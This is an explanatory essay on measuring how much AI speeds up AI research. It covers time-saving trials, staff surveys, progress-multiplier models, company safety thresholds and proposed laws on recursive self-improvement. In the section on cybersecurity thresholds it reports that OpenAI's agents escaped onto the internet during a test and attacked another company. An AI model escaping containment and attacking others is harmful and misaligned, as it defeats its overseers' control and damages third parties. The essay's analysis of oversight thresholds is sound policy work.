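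Without AI, nobody would have spent those four years, and the errors would have remained. The company therefore gained the value of having fewer errors. That could be a lot, but its managers had apparently never thought the fixes worth four years of an engineer's time. Unless they misjudged this, the fixes were worth less than four engineer-years.

The same problem affects estimates based on records of people's conversations with AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) explains why a tenfold time saving in such records doesn't mean that people create ten times as much value. Without AI, people would have skipped some of the tasks. The records also leave out the hours in which people worked without AI, presumably often because it wouldn't have helped. And an estimate of how long a typical experienced engineer would have taken may be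 too high for the person who did the work, since people tend to specialise.

Weighting tasks by how people worked before AI doesn't fully solve this. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. People regularly use Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and Tamkin and McCrory estimate that it cuts the time that work takes by 80%. The weights come from pre-AI work, but the 80% comes from the requests people brought to Claude. A translator may save 80% of the time on a paragraph that suits Claude and much less on the rest of a legal document, though both count as the same task in a list of occupational tasks.

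### METR's trials

METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025. According to Fortune (2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks from projects they were already working on. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and the developers recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them faster, and on average they overestimated its effect on their time by 40 percentage points.

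Coding agents have improved greatly since early 2025, so the 19% slowdown in METR's trial is now of historical interest. The trial also involved experienced developers working on familiar projects, who may have had less to gain from AI than others. But it is still valuable evidence of how badly people can judge their own speed, because METR asked the developers about the same work that it timed.

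In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the earlier trial needed 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers needed 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. The returning developers went from slower to faster with AI, as one would expect if the tools had improved, but their interval overlaps the one from the earlier trial.

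METR considers the new results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Suppose this developer has one such task and nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial will show no time saved. METR therefore thinks its estimates of the time saved are probably too low. It adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error, but the missing developers may include those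 who use AI most.

Some developers in the trial were also less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon tasks that are slow without AI, the remaining ones make working without it look faster than it is. Some developers also wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the times with and without AI weren't for quite the same work.

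Agents make it hard even to record how long a task takes. A developer may start an agent and work on something else until it finishes. They could record the whole wait, which is closer to elapsed time, or only the minutes they spent on the agent, which are closer to labour time. If developers make different choices, the average measures neither elapsed time nor labour time.

METR has considered several changes. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the conditions. Giving everyone a fixed set of tasks would prevent people from choosing which ones to submit, but the work would be less like their own. Assigning each person to do all their tasks either with or without AI would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks, but more people would probably refuse, and METR would need a larger sample for the same precision. All these options get more expensive as AI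 improves, because someone has to do half the work without it. At $50 an hour, the long task in the example costs $100 with AI and $1,000 without.

AI companies could avoid much of this by comparing the current model with last year's instead of with no AI. A researcher who won't go back to writing code by hand might accept an older agent for a few weeks, so people would do the work under both conditions. If the company repeated the trial every year, it could multiply the yearly speedups to estimate the total since the first trial. Each comparison would use that year's mix of work, so the total would depend somewhat on how the mix changed.

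### What technical workers report

Surveys avoid the problem of refusal because respondents only have to imagine working without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked about speed, meaning how much longer respondents' tasks would have taken without AI, and about value. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question.

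METR asked about value in three ways:

- how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, the team would need to hire as replacements
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI

If people had reasoned carefully, their answers for the months and the fraction should have matched, because someone who produces half the value in a month needs two months to produce all of it. The answers differed noticeably. METR also expected people to ask for more copies than months, since several people can't divide up work perfectly, but the answers didn't clearly show this. Respondents may have put a number on a general impression of AI instead of working out each quantity. The answers were still moderately correlated, so the impression was at least fairly stable.

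METR predicted the direction of the gap between speed and value, since people do extra work when AI makes it quick to do. METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

Two findings suggest that the answers are too high. First, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected their guesses because they knew about the 2025 trial, but they may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. Second, METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. Two had public work that it could check, and it was confident that both had exaggerated. It doubted another two, believed that one did have agents doing an impressive amount of work, and knew too little about the remaining two.

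The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. METR paid about 70% of participants, $200 on average. The payments may have attracted some people who were less interested in AI, but nobody knows whether that offsets the bias.

METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was worth 29% of their salary. This suggests they do find AI useful, but employees don't keep most of the value they create, so it doesn't confirm a particular gain in output. METR estimated the salaries with a language model and considers this part of the survey weak evidence.

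### Anthropic's fourfold figure

Anthropic's much higher figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people across its research teams. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much output. The model's system card describes a wide spread of answers and gives a geometric mean of about four.

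Restricting the question to projects that staff would have done anyway excludes work like the 800 fixes, but it may not exclude extra tasks within a project, such as a dashboard that makes the results nicer to look at. A fourfold gain on the old mix of work is also a strong claim. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to speed up tasks that used to take more than 75% of people's working time, so anyone who spent a quarter of their time on meetings or thinking that AI hasn't sped up can't have gained fourfold.

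Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised Anthropic in April for publishing the fourfold figure without the question or the method. It guessed, with low confidence, that AI was as useful to the company as making its staff about 1.55 times as fast at everything, and said that well-informed Anthropic employees would probably give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. Anthropic has since described the comparison it asked staff to make and said it expects the true gain in March to have been somewhat lower than fourfold, though it still finds the general claim plausible.

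When the answers vary so much, neither a geometric mean nor a median gives the gain for the company as a whole. If everyone had produced the same amount before, and half the staff then gained nothing while the other half became 16 times as productive, the geometric mean would be 4 but total output would be 8.5 times as high. METR does note that a geometric mean is reasonable if people's errors are proportional to their answers.

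First impressions of a new model can also be too generous. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff claimed that it had made major research contributions on its own. The company followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it wouldn't have found contributions that people had underrated. It also suspected that clarifying the question in conversation would have lowered the numbers in its 18-person survey about replacing entry-level researchers, as it had for the previous model.

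### Whether repeated surveys can show a trend

A survey with a large but constant error could still show how fast AI's contribution is growing. If people always report twice the true gain, a rise in their answers from 2 to 3 means the true gain rose by half, from 1 to 1.5. But there is little evidence on what kind of error people make, or on whether it is constant.

In the 2025 trial, tasks took 119% as long with AI as without, but developers believed they took 79% as long. Their estimate was too low by about 40 percentage points, or by a factor of about 1.5, and these two descriptions give different corrections for other reports. Someone who reports a threefold speedup believes the work takes 33% as long as it would without AI. Adding 40 points to that time gives a true speedup of about 1.4 times, while multiplying it by 1.5 gives 2 times. For a reported fourfold speedup, the results are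 about 1.5 and 2.7 times. So if reports rise from threefold to fourfold, the true speedup has risen by a third if people's errors are proportional, but by only 13% if they are always off by the same number of points.

None of these corrections estimates the true gain today, because each applies the error that 16 developers made in early 2025 to other people and much better tools. METR knows of no other study that compared a survey with a field experiment for the same people and the same measure.

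Respondents to METR's survey answered the same question about March 2025, March 2026 and March 2027, and the medians were 1.3, 2 and 2.5 times. The increase is plausible, but it isn't a measured trend, because respondents gave all three answers in one sitting in early 2026, recalling the first and forecasting the last. People who are impressed by their current tools may remember the old ones as worse than they seemed at the time. March 2025 also falls within the period of the first trial, whose developers believed they were faster when they were slower.

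A change in the mix of work can also produce a trend. The researcher now spends two hours a day coding, ten times as fast as by hand. If the next model doubles that speed and the researcher still codes for two hours, the day's work would take 48 hours by hand instead of 28. The gain measured on the new mix of work rises 71%, from 2.8 to 4.8 times, while the gain measured on the old mix rises only 5%, from 1.82 to 1.90 times. The value of the work rises about 15%. If people answer a survey by imagining their current tasks without AI, their answers will therefore rise much faster than the value of their work.

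Anthropic's surveys are hard to compare because their sample sizes differ so much. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The poll about Mythos Preview had 130 respondents. A change in the average may reflect who answered instead of what the models can do.

METR hopes to survey the same participants again and to have AI companies run similar surveys. It could then compare people's forecasts for 2027 with what they report in 2027. A match would show that respondents are consistent, though both answers could still be wrong. METR also recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, because they see the work of many employees and may be less attached to their own way of working. Employees themselves will find it harder each year to imagine working without AI, as fewer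 of them will have done the job that way.

The best check would be to time a small sample of the work. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies both survey staff and run trials that compare people working with and without AI, but they warn that trials take much more effort. Not every trial would need to be large. A company could randomly assign a few dozen tasks to this year's or last year's model, ask staff afterwards how much time they thought they saved, and compare their answers with the measured saving. Repeating this would show whether people's errors were growing or shrinking, and the company could use the results to correct the larger survey.

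## From time saved to faster AI progress

The progress multiplier measures how much AI assistance speeds up AI progress. It is the rate of progress with AI assistance divided by the rate without it, with other inputs held fixed. A company could know exactly how much time AI saves and still not know its progress multiplier.

The example project takes 13 days with AI and 18 without, so a team that runs such projects one after another can finish 28 a year instead of 20. If every project improves the models equally, the team makes progress 1.38 times as fast. But 28 projects need 140 days on the cluster, compared with 100 days for 20 projects. If experiment compute stays fixed at 100 days a year, the team still completes 20 projects and the multiplier is 1, unless people use the time they save to choose better experiments or shorten the runs.

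### How a productivity gain shrinks on the way

Labour is only one input to research. If it has a weight of one third and the elasticity of substitution is 1, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power each year, and faster research doesn't directly speed up that growth.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so their product grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one, so the product has to grow 81-fold. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

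When compute and algorithms contribute equally, as they do here, and research makes algorithmic progress *m* times as fast, the progress multiplier is (1 + *m*)/2. If algorithmic progress speeds up in proportion to research effort, the fourfold productivity gain raises *m* to 1.6 and the multiplier to 1.3. A multiplier of 2 would require staff to be 27 times as productive. With Greenblatt's higher exponent of 0.55 for labour, about seven times would be enough.

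Even this multiplier shrinks if AI's contribution stops growing, because improvements get harder to find. As an example, consider Jones's model of research with *λ* and *β* set to 1, and with research effort and efficiency both normally tripling each year. If AI suddenly doubles research effort, algorithmic progress is twice as fast at first, but only 1.2 times as fast after a year and 1.06 times after two. The company ends up about seven and a half months ahead of where it would have been, and then progresses at the old pace.

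### Anthropic's twofold test

Anthropic's models would cross its policy's threshold for automated research if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They would also cross it if AI progress underwent a "dramatic acceleration" for reasons that probably relate to automation.

For an acceleration to count as dramatic under the policy, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of "the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", rather than to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.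 Finally, it must seem likely that the trend would bring even greater acceleration if it continued.

An earlier version of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress in capabilities. The difference is large, since staff who believe they are four times as productive would have met a test of doubled productivity long ago.

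To pass the test, progress has to be faster than both baselines, but automation only has to be a plausible cause. The baselines will also get harder to defend, because the years without significant AI contributions are getting further away and the company has changed in many other ways since then.

### What Anthropic found

When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it used the Epoch Capabilities Index to check whether capabilities were rising faster. It divided the slope of the index after a chosen date by the slope before it. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the model's system card, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 depending on the date. Most of that range is above the test's threshold of 2, so the ratio alone could have met the test.

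The ratio varies so much because it depends heavily on one model, Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's version of the index, its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend. If the new slope starts six months before Mythos Preview, those extra points raise it to about 25 points a year, or 1.9 times the old slope. If it starts three months before, the slope is about 37 points a year, or 2.7 times the old one. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released soon afterwards, was only about 1 point above the old trend, within the usual error.

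Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the acceleration. It traced the gains to advances made by human researchers, and pointed out that the index lags because Mythos Preview's score reflects the help its developers had from earlier models. It also argued that a fourfold gain in productivity doesn't speed up progress fourfold.

The timing is good evidence for Anthropic's view, since the earlier models were weaker. Tracing an advance to a person is less conclusive, because a researcher may have had the idea while AI ran the experiments that showed it worked. To find how AI affected the date of an advance, Anthropic would need to know how long those experiments would have taken without AI. The system card doesn't include enough detail for outsiders to check.

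Anthropic reached the same result for Claude Opus 5 in July. It judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's research staff and did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic still found no doubling of the pace of progress but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic considers its internal research significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. If research is less than twice as fast, overall progress is probably well below the threshold, because part of that progress comes from training compute. But the estimate of research speed is Anthropic's own judgment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps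 govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

### METR's criticism of the February report

METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR agreed that these models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research.

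The most important question in the report's survey of 16 staff was how likely it was that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "<50%". If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that it was unlikely.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and said they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but warned that following up only with people who report high risk can bias a survey downwards. One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards, but Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

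The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drops the complaint about the miscounted answer and one minor criticism, because METR expected Anthropic to correct both problems. It keeps the other criticisms. METR discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though the company didn't ask for any redactions.

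The February report took the absence of full automation as sufficient reason to consider the risk low. METR's most important objection was that AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, and that this alone could make progress much faster. A survey about replacing entry-level researchers would be a poor way to detect that, because people would still have their jobs.

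METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1%", and suggested that Anthropic also track algorithmic efficiency and its spending on each research input. The later poll about Mythos Preview was much larger, but its respondents judged their own productivity. Redwood Research still considers such self-reports among the best evidence available, especially for models the public can't use, provided companies also ask managers and explain precisely what they are measuring. Surveys can at least detect a change before it appears in a finished model.

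### Reading the multiplier from outside

Outsiders can look for a change in the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. If that pace doubled, the score would be about 4 points above the old trend after three months. Mythos Preview was further than that above Anthropic's trend, and the next model was almost back on it, so three months is too short to establish a sustained doubling. After a year, the gap would be 15 points and much harder to attribute to one unusual model.

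A single improvement can also look like the start of an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), and they assume that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. A one-time doubling of efficiency would then add 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points, roughly as much as three months of doubled progress. They expect AI to cause "growth spurts" of this kind because it helps more with some parts of training than with others. For example, if the software that runs calculations on the chips reaches 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. After that, progress slows again unless AI also speeds up the other parts.

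Even a sustained rise in the slope wouldn't show what caused it. If yearly growth in either training compute or efficiency went from threefold to ninefold, the index would gain the same extra 7 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies roughly doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. A change in any of these growth rates could change the slope.

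Time horizons show how easily one can credit AI with an acceleration it didn't cause. Anthropic writes that the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles about every four months instead of every seven, which makes growth 1.75 times as fast. But in the company's examples, the horizon rose from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later (about four and a half doublings), and to 12 hours a year after that (three doublings). Growth was faster before Anthropic released its coding agent than after, at least for these three models.

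Researchers can try to remove the effect of training compute by estimating algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. They usually calculate it as the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain, so any error in the compute figures causes an error in the efficiency estimate. Since 2024, the period in which AI's contribution has grown most, companies have published little about the compute used to train their models.

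The estimates also differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of threefold growth a year for the main stage of training, and estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process. On a logarithmic scale, tenfold growth a year is 1.8 times as fast as 3.5-fold growth, so the gap between these two estimates is almost as large as the doubling Anthropic is looking for. For a fixed and easily measured target, the loss that GPT-2 reached in 2019, training time fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. That figure is more certain but is of little use for judging recent models, which do things GPT-2 couldn't.

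A good estimate of efficiency still wouldn't isolate AI's contribution, because more staff and more experiments also improve algorithms. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues more generally that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI's improvements are feeding on themselves. Burtsev borrows the idea of a reproduction number from epidemiology:

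*R = χ × a / σ*

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, *χ* is the fraction of that benefit that remains after review, testing and other bottlenecks, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *R* is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next generation. Spending more on research speeds up progress but doesn't change *R* in the simplest version of the model. A company could therefore progress quickly with *R* below 1, or have *R* just above 1 for some time before anyone noticed.

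Burtsev's model also implies that a test of one company may miss an acceleration in the industry, since companies learn from each other. Suppose two identical companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own improvements and 0.5 from the other company's. Neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. To measure these quantities, researchers would have to follow improvements through several generations of models, which nobody has done.

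### How strong the feedback needs to be

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate roughly, from existing data, when AI progress would keep accelerating even if staff and compute stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This differs from whether progress is twice as fast today, because AI could double the pace once without starting self-sustaining acceleration, or start it while the pace was still close to normal.

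Their condition follows the loop from better algorithms to better models and back to better algorithms:

*return to research × rise in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1*

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort are both assumed to triple each year, so the return is 1. A unit of efficiency is a 2.7-fold improvement, worth 6.5 index points. Each additional index point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

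For comparison, they spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clearly established benefit for engineers, and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives about 9% per point, below the 15% required. They consider fourfold a likely overestimate, so on these assumptions it looks fairly safe to conclude that acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining.

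The 9% is also a gain in people's productivity, while the condition requires a gain in research effort. If labour has a weight of one third, a 9% productivity gain raises research effort by only about 3%. A smaller mismatch is that staff were judging Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

However, the recent return may be higher than the average over all 16 points. If AI had brought no benefit over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain over the last eight, the recent return would be 17% a point. That is above the threshold if productivity is treated as research effort, but it falls to about 6% with a labour weight of one third. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has probably been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

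The threshold itself depends on how fast algorithms improve. If research effort still triples each year and each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency is still worth 6.5 points, the different estimates of efficiency give these results:

| Growth in efficiency per year | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
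| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the 9% exceeds the threshold and the conclusion reverses. But tenfold growth doesn't fit well with the other numbers. At 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain, it would account for all 15 points the index gains each year, leaving none for training compute. Either the tenfold estimate is too high or efficiency adds less to the index than compute does, and in the second case the threshold would rise again.

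Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge evidence that algorithms and compute don't have equal effects. Many past algorithmic improvements helped most at large scale. In their extreme case, better algorithms bring no benefit until there is enough training compute to use them, so automated research would stall if compute stopped growing. On the other hand, their calibration leaves out the revenue from better models, which companies can spend on chips and data. They expect this feedback to work more slowly than the feedback through algorithms, but it makes an acceleration easier to sustain.

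Another way to estimate the rise in research effort is to multiply *γ*, the value of better models relative to more copies, by the share of research spending that goes to inference compute. If *γ* is 0.3, the top of its estimated range, inference would have to make up 51% of spending to reach the threshold. If *γ* is 0.15, the bottom of the range, even 100% wouldn't be enough. If the share is 10%, each index point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. The evidence for *γ* is weak, and so is the evidence for these numbers, but they show why the hundredfold rise OpenAI reported in the share of research compute going to coding agents is hard to interpret. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would matter little here, while a rise from 0.5% to 50% could be enough at the higher value of *γ*.

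In a note on the paper, two of its authors at METR call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Better data could improve it considerably, and the paper asks AI companies to publish:

- the compute used to train recent models, from which others could estimate algorithmic efficiency
- total research spending and how much goes to staff, experiments, inference and data
- how much progress AI, people and mixed teams make on real training problems for a given budget
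- trials of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity

The spending figures should be the easiest to provide, since companies already need them for their accounts, but they would reveal a good deal to competitors. The trials would be more informative about AI's effect. A trial comparing a new model with an older one would directly measure the gain per index point.

### The dispute over current acceleration

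Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, claims that AI is drastically speeding up progress, while the writer Ramez Naam interprets the measured rates as flat. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published estimates of how much AI speeds up coding. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because coding can get much faster while progress speeds up only a little. A progress multiplier of 1.3, the result above for staff who are four times as productive, would raise the index's growth from 15 points a year to 19.5. After three months, the index would be only about one point above its old trend, too little to distinguish from noise.

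A drastic acceleration of progress itself would be easier to detect. If the pace had doubled for a full year, the best models should be about 15 points above the old trend, unless the benchmarks had become too easy to show the difference. An index that is still on the old trend is good evidence against a doubling that began a year ago, but weak evidence against one that began this summer, especially since companies use new models internally before releasing them.

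METR's October 2026 estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier seems to support Amodei. But a comparison with the previous year can include the effect of extra chips and staff, which Anthropic's test is meant to exclude. Anthropic could also have doubled its pace of development without its released models yet improving twice as fast.

Forecasts differ partly for the same reason. In August 2025, METR found that experts gave a median chance of 20%, and experienced forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is more recent, but it is also about a different event, since an AI system could build its successor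 alone and still have to wait for the same chips as a human team.

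## Whether these measures could anchor a legal threshold

The dispute over how fast AI research is accelerating would matter much more if a law depended on the answer. AI companies' own safety rules already do, and some politicians want to restrict the use of AI to build more powerful AI. But an estimate precise enough to inform a company's judgment may not be precise enough to determine whether the company is breaking the law.

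### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a set of voluntary rules for managing severe risks, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect, compared with 2024, is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". OpenAI must tighten its security when a model reaches this level.

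OpenAI's Critical level means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it either by a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or by a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The faster pace must last "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. At this level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

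The two levels are much further apart than they look. The lower level, one assistant per researcher, at most doubles research labour. With fixed compute and an elasticity of substitution of 1, doubling labour multiplies research effort by 1.3 if labour has a weight of one third, or by 1.5 with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55. The higher level, a fivefold rise in research effort, would take 125 times the labour under the first assumption or 19 times under the second. Nearly all of the acceleration that people worry about could therefore happen between the two levels, where OpenAI's only specific commitment for self-improvement is better security.

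It is also unclear when a company reaches the High level. Suppose the people in the example project worked without AI in 2024. AI displaces 0.77 of a researcher's labour, or about 0.4 for each of the two team members, so neither has the equivalent of a full assistant. But without AI, the team would need three extra people to finish as early, or 1.5 assistants for each member.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has a level for speed and a level for automation. The speed level applies when AI makes progress substantially faster than it was between 2020 and 2024, for example, twice as fast. The automation level applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team that tries to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. Anthropic's test, a doubling of the rate of progress in capabilities, is similar to the speed level but has a different baseline.

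*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's fivefold line comes too late. If "several months" means six, a company would make two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the line applied (the post rounds this up to three years). The post also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generation or explain how to compare two releases. Nobody outside the company checks the result either. In the system card for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator.

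OpenAI's cybersecurity levels show that a vague threshold can be hard to apply to a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped onto the internet during a test and attacked another company. Fortune (2026) reported a dispute about whether this put the model at the Critical level. One expert thought that level might require a more severe kind of attack, such as taking control of an operating system's core. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. A cybersecurity threshold should be easier to apply than one for AI's contribution to research, since an attack either works or doesn't.

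OpenAI may soon change these levels. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. Under certain conditions, OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without similar protections. A law could remove that option, but the law would need clearer definitions.

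### Proposals for new laws

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reproduces in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a considerably higher bar, describing AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.

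According to the press release, the bill would also halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The summary gives no way to measure this capacity. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But researchers at METR point out that some people use this term for any use of AI models to help build better ones, while others reserve it for fully autonomous growth. The broad definition would cover every company whose researchers use coding agents, but no company is publicly known to meet the narrow one.

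The difference would matter greatly to the people involved, since the bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but any bill could still meet resistance from the White House, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

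Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside tests and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside the company. A speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, and the pace of development would depend on progress in safety. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the speed limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that tying pace to safety would let the government block the training or use of a model whose capabilities pass certain limits without matching progress in safeguards.

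None of these principles requires anyone to measure AI's share of research or the speedup it causes. But Chan and colleagues expect policymakers to face questions such as whether to require a minimum level of human involvement and how to adjust regulatory thresholds to the actual pace of automation.

### What the law already counts

Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* lists the European Union's AI Act among the official documents that treat automated AI research as a key concern. But the Act's numerical threshold is for training compute. If training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risks, and its developer has extra duties such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 operations.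 California reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Training compute is fairly easy to calculate. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments needs about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones. Lawyers can still dispute what to include, such as the compute used to generate artificial training data. But a company knows the approximate total before it starts training, and the EU requires it to give notice within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold.

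Training compute tracks risk only loosely. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, after two years 10^25 operations achieve what used to take 9 × 10^25. A company could also automate all its research without using any more compute for its final training run. Lawmakers can accept a crude measure because crossing the threshold mostly leads to testing and paperwork. In the EU, companies can argue that a particular model isn't dangerous, and the European Commission can change the threshold.

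US tax law has a threshold that more closely resembles one based on AI's share of research. To qualify for the research tax credit, "substantially all" of a company's activities on a product or process must be part of a process of experimentation. Treasury rules define this as at least 80%, which the company can measure by cost or on another reasonable basis that it applies consistently.

Whether a project met a similar 80% test for AI would depend almost entirely on what the percentage measured. In the example project, AI writes 90% of the code, saves 59% of the labour and takes over tasks that made up 44% of the old critical path. It takes part in 50% of the tasks, or exactly 80% if the planning software lists the coding as ten tasks.

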